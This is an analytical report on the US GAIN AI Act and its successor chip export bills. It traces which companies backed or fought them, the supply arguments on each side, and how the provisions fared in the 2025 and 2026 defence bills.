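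In early September Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that selling H20s had no effect on its supply of other products. Supporters of the bill could point to Jensen Huang, who had told investors a few days earlier that H100s and H200s were "sold out". Nvidia replied that its cloud partners had rented out all the H100s and H200s they had online, but that Nvidia itself had enough in stock to fill new orders promptly.

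Both statements can be true, since a cloud company can run out of chips to rent while Nvidia still has some to sell. But Nvidia's reply about H100s and H200s did not address Blackwell, the generation that the largest American customers most wanted. Under the bill, a seller judging whether an export would cause a backlog would also have had to consider what it told its investors, so remarks like Huang's about being sold out would have made the certification harder to sign.

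The evidence on shared inputs favours the bill's supporters. The H20 uses much the same parts as the H200, which the Institute for Progress had found to compete with other American AI chips for supplies. In October 2025 TSMC told investors that its capacity for AI chips was very tight in both chipmaking and packaging. The same month SK Hynix, Nvidia's main supplier of high-bandwidth memory, said customers had already booked its output for 2026. With supplies this tight, making more H20s would displace other products, though not necessarily chips meant for American buyers.

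The 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by April 2025 equalled between a quarter and a third of Nvidia's expected output for the year. A Blackwell chip contains about twice as much processor silicon as an H20, so the wafers for that order might have yielded some 650,000 Blackwells. This is a rough upper limit, since Blackwell also needs more memory and packaging that is harder to make. The estimate applies only to chips not yet made, but the backlog certification also covered H20s already in a warehouse.

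More chips might not have helped the hyperscalers straight away. In an interview at the start of November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his problem was no longer the supply of chips but a lack of powered buildings to put them in, and that he might have chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in. This fits OpenAI's request in March for priority on turbines and transformers but not on chips. Nadella's account weakens the claim that Chinese orders were holding back the largest American buyers, though smaller firms without Microsoft's purchasing power may have been in a different position.

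### The bill's effect on American chipmakers

Critics also argued that the bill would damage the companies it regulated. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the bill would hurt American chipmakers abroad without making the country safer. It describes the bill as one of a series of controls that includes the diffusion rule. Brookings argues that the certification could weaken the American lead in AI rather than protect it. According to Baker Botts, other opponents feared that too many controls would drive partner countries to rival suppliers, and wanted Washington to promote exports of American chips, models and software together.

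The worry about reliability has some merit. A foreign customer could agree a price, wait six weeks, and then lose the whole order because of a late delivery in Texas that it knew nothing about. Few buyers would plan a data centre around that risk if they had another choice.

The September amendment would have done wider damage than the November bill. It was comparable to the diffusion rule because it required licences for much of the world and left the list of countries of concern to intelligence officials. The November bill was much less like that rule. Under it, a buyer in Poland or India without a parent company in a country of concern would have faced no new requirement, and a trusted American cloud company could have served that buyer more easily than before. The lost sales would have been mostly in China, where successive administrations had deliberately restricted chips. Critics who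 thought those restrictions were a mistake could see the bill as making things worse, but their objection applied to the whole policy since 2022.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that campaigned for the bill, saw chips as the American advantage that most needed protecting. In *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, MacKenzie compared them to a jet engine for the country's AI industry. After the Senate vote, in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, MacKenzie pointed to the B30A, a chip Nvidia was developing for China that would outperform both the H20 and the H100. The B30A strengthens the group's case because it belongs to the Blackwell generation, which American cloud companies were waiting to buy, whereas Nvidia could argue that they did not want H20s. Each B30A would have used parts that could have gone into a Blackwell chip for those companies.

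## Who backed and who fought the GAIN AI Act, September 2025 to December 2026

Congress passes the NDAA every year, so attaching the GAIN AI Act to it gave the proposal a better chance than most bills have. The Senate and House each pass their own version, and leaders from both chambers then negotiate a single text. The House passed its version, which contained nothing similar to the GAIN AI Act, on 10 September 2025, eight days after Banks and Warren submitted their amendment. Even if the Senate kept the amendment, the negotiators could drop it.

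### The amendment in the Senate

The proposal split Republicans. Tom Cotton, the third-ranking Republican in the Senate, endorsed it on 11 September, according to *Jim Banks’ AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025), which excerpts a National Review article. Banks told the magazine that the bill put "America First" and would not restrict exports to allies. But partners that were not close allies had some reason to doubt him, because the September text's licence requirement was wide.

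David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, asked senators to drop the amendment. He had defended the sale of H20s to China that summer, arguing that it was better for Chinese developers to depend on American chips than on Huawei's. Other officials made a narrower objection. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* reports their view that the law might be unnecessary because the Commerce Department already had the power to control exports. The department did have that legal power, but the bill's supporters worried about how it would use it, since it had restricted the H20 in April and licensed it again in August.

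The Senate passed its NDAA with the amendment on 9 October. The 77–20 vote was on the whole defence bill, so it is weak evidence of how many senators supported the chip provision. House members introduced their own GAIN AI Act on 31 October, six days before the revised Senate bill. The NDAA negotiators could have used the new wording even if neither bill passed by itself.

### Which companies supported it

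Most of the evidence about the chip buyers comes from a Wall Street Journal report of 13 November, a week after the revised Senate bill. The Journal cited people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic did not immediately respond to its questions (Reuters, *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports*, Business Recorder, 2025).

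The Journal reported that Microsoft had publicly backed the bill. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* also listed the company as a supporter in December. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for Amazon, since others can check a public endorsement. But neither the Reuters story nor Nextgov/FCW quotes the endorsement or gives its date.

Microsoft's likely motive depends on when it endorsed the bill. The 6 November version included an exemption for trusted companies that would have made it easier for Microsoft to ship chips to its own data centres abroad. The September amendment offered Microsoft much less, and might have made some of those shipments harder. The exemption is an obvious reason for Microsoft to have endorsed the bill after the change. If it did so earlier, it was probably more interested in getting chips ahead of Chinese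 buyers, or in limiting Chinese competitors. The reports are consistent with an endorsement before or after the change.

Officials in Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff that they favoured the bill, according to the Journal's unnamed sources. Amazon depends on Nvidia for chips, so it had good reason to keep its support quiet. But private support committed it to very little, because it could have held back or changed its mind without explaining itself.

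The Journal also named Anthropic as a supporter. The Reuters summary includes no quote from the company, but the report is plausible given Anthropic's other statements. In March 2025, Anthropic urged the White House to restrict the H20 by name, which OpenAI did not do in its submission that month. In 2026, Anthropic openly supported stricter chip bills.

The Journal reported that Meta and Google had taken no position. Google had interests on both sides because it bought many Nvidia chips and also designed its own. Trump had not taken a position either, although his adviser was working against the bill.

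Neither Reuters nor Nextgov/FCW lists OpenAI on either side. In its March submission, OpenAI favoured strict controls on China but did not ask for priority on chips, so the submission doesn't show whether it backed the Act. OpenAI had a new reason to avoid a fight with Nvidia, which had announced in September that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. But Anthropic continued to campaign for tighter controls after Nvidia agreed in November to invest up to $10 billion in it.

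### Nvidia's case against the bill

Nvidia was the bill's most prominent opponent, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, also opposed it. In September 2025 Nvidia said the bill was meant to solve "a problem that does not exist" and would restrict competition worldwide in every industry that used mainstream computing chips. In December Jensen Huang called the bill even more harmful to the United States than the AI diffusion rule, a comparison that fit the September amendment better than the November bill.

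Huang argued more broadly that keeping American chips out of China helps Huawei. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. AI developers write their software for a particular family of chips, and most use CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. If Chinese developers have to use Huawei's chips, they will improve the software for them, which makes the chips more attractive to other customers. Huawei can also spend the revenue on designing better chips, which it might eventually export to countries that now buy from Nvidia.

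This account of how a rival could grow is reasonable, but it depends on Huawei being able to make enough chips, and Chinese production in 2025 was a small fraction of Nvidia's. It also depends on the Chinese government letting companies buy American chips when they are available, and in the autumn of 2025 the government was discouraging them from buying Nvidia's.

The argument also applies more directly to a ban than to the GAIN AI Act, which would have let Chinese customers buy chips that Americans did not want, if BIS agreed. Nvidia could have met the bill's conditions and sold to China when chips were plentiful. But during a shortage, with American orders running months late, the bill might have left Chinese customers with nothing, as a ban would.

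Microsoft's reasons for supporting the bill are less well documented than Nvidia's for opposing it, but Brad Smith's Senate testimony in May allows some comparison. Smith and Huang both warned that customers who could not get American technology would turn to Huawei. Smith meant countries such as Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, where Microsoft wanted to build data centres. Only Huang applied this reasoning to China itself.

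Satya Nadella's remark that Microsoft lacked powered buildings rather than chips gave some support to Nvidia's argument that Americans were not short of chips. But Microsoft could still have wanted the bill for its other effects. Although both companies had disliked the diffusion rule, the November bill would have burdened Nvidia's sales to China and eased Microsoft's shipments elsewhere.

### How the bill dropped out of the NDAA

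Fortune (2025) reported that Huang met Trump on 3 December 2025, while negotiators were settling the final text, and then met separately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. That committee handles export controls in the Senate, so its members had a large say in whether the provision survived.

The same week, two people familiar with the negotiations told Nextgov/FCW that they did not expect the final NDAA to include the GAIN AI Act. One said, "Maybe GAIN is dead," but was more hopeful about a separate measure to restrict American investment in Chinese technology. The text negotiators released on 7 December included limits on investment in China but not the GAIN AI Act. Trump signed the bill on 18 December.

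The bill's main sponsors, Warren and Banks, both accused Nvidia of fighting it. In a 2026 statement published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren criticised Huang for lobbying to kill the bill. At a hearing in December 2026, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

The $5 million figure comes from Banks, and lobbying disclosures can't show whether Nvidia spent all of it on this bill. American companies disclose their total lobbying costs each quarter and list the subjects they lobbied on, but they don't have to split the costs by subject. Nvidia had a lot of other business in Washington that year, including tariffs and the H20 licences.

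It is also hard to say how much the lobbying mattered. Faisal writes that the White House backed Nvidia's effort to remove the bill. Republican negotiators had reason to listen to the White House whether or not Nvidia had hired lobbyists. Nvidia may have done more to persuade the White House than to persuade Congress, since Huang had regular access to Trump, but the administration had its own reasons for wanting to sell chips to China.

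### The H200 decision and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December, the day after the negotiators released their text, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25% of the revenue. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips there.

The GAIN AI Act would have mattered more for the H200 than for the H20. The H200 has more than six times the H20's total processing performance, and American companies were still buying and renting it, so some of them might well have claimed H200s bound for China.

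The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into a rule in January 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls within both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800.

The seller must certify that the United States has enough of the chip, and that making more for China will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they are exported. The rule also limits sales to China to half of what the seller has shipped to American customers, measured by processing performance. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could sell up to 500,000 to China.

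Banks later said that this rule had incorporated the core principles of his bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Its certification on American supply does closely resemble the one in the GAIN AI Act. But the rule does not make Nvidia advertise chips to American buyers before exporting them, and it gives those buyers no right to claim them. It also does not give Microsoft the exemption for trusted companies. And BIS can change the rule without asking Congress, which the sponsors had wanted to prevent.

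The rule did not bring Nvidia a lasting H200 business in China. By December 2026 the company had stopped its licensed sales of the chips there and told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Faisal. It had still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the latest quarter.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The next bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, was stricter. It would ban exports of the most advanced AI chips, such as Blackwells, to countries of concern for 18 months. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026, and Banks announced on 14 July that he had secured its inclusion in the Senate's NDAA for fiscal year 2027. Banks presented the bill as support for Trump, whose policy already kept those chips from China, but it would also stop Trump from changing that policy during the 18 months.

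For less advanced chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not undermine American supply or divert factory capacity. The GAIN AI Act had put that duty on the seller. The department would also have to certify that the exports broke no existing controls on who could use the chips or for what, and that they would not help unauthorised users reach the chips remotely. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence. (Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, describes the 18 months as the length of the review by Congress, but Banks's office and Faisal both give it as the length of the ban.)

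American buyers would gain less directly from this bill. Banks's summary does not mention a right of first refusal or say whether the Senate text exempts trusted companies. Cloud companies might lose some business. Faisal reports that the bill would restrict Chinese AI companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, which American cloud companies could legally rent to them in 2025. The GAIN AI Act did not restrict that trade, so Microsoft's and Amazon's support for that act in 2025 is weak evidence of what they thought of its successor.

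Two related bills moved with the GAIN AI Act. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips so that the government could detect smuggling, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. By September, all three were in the Senate managers' package, a group of amendments that the senators in charge of the NDAA assembled for the floor. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

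### The companies in 2026

Anthropic took the clearest position. In a January interview at Davos, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In July the company urged tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were catching up by training on the output of American models without permission (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

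In September Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, over the three chip bills. Anthropic supported all three, Curi reported, while the council had written to the Armed Services Committees asking them to remove the bills from the NDAA. The council argued that the bills would hurt American companies in world markets.

OpenAI, Google and Nvidia were members of the council, which said its membership was "aligned" against the bills. The 2026 reports give no clearer indication of OpenAI's position, but this is weak evidence because a trade association can announce a consensus that some members don't share. Anthropic had disagreed with the council while still a member. OpenAI did not leave, but opposing the bills would be hard to reconcile with its March 2025 request for strict controls on China.

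Microsoft and Amazon had also belonged to the council. If they were still members in September 2026, the council was claiming to speak for two companies that had reportedly supported the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. Curi does not give either company's own view of the new bills.

*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. In *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026), a November Reuters story in The Straits Times, a former congressional staff member who had dealt with Nvidia described the company as the biggest opponent of the AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security bills. Nvidia declined to comment to Reuters, and the White House did not comment on the bills.

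Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to US customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic supported it. On 3 December 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee, and told reporters that the act would harm the United States. Congress left the measure out of that year's final defense bill.

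Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), does not mention the AI OVERWATCH Act or the GAIN AI Act. He still argued that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology, but he also wrote that "America should always have access to the most advanced chips first" and have more of them than any other country. This is close to the GAIN AI Act's stated purpose, and Banks responded by asking Huang how he could now support a bill he had paid lobbyists to fight. Huang had endorsed the principle but not a law to enforce it. In 2025 Nvidia had maintained that it already served American customers first.

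Huang's position had changed more on smuggling. Nvidia denied that anyone was smuggling its chips into China until the Justice Department brought charges in 2025, according to The Straits Times. Huang now told senators that smuggling was happening and that no company could stop it alone. That week, Nvidia had announced that it would require some foreign cloud customers to run software that can track its chips. The Chip Security Act would require something similar, but Huang did not endorse the bill in his written testimony.

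Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills for the first time on the day of the hearing, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal says Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that they expected to release the final NDAA within days. Both chambers would still have to pass it, and Trump would have to sign it.
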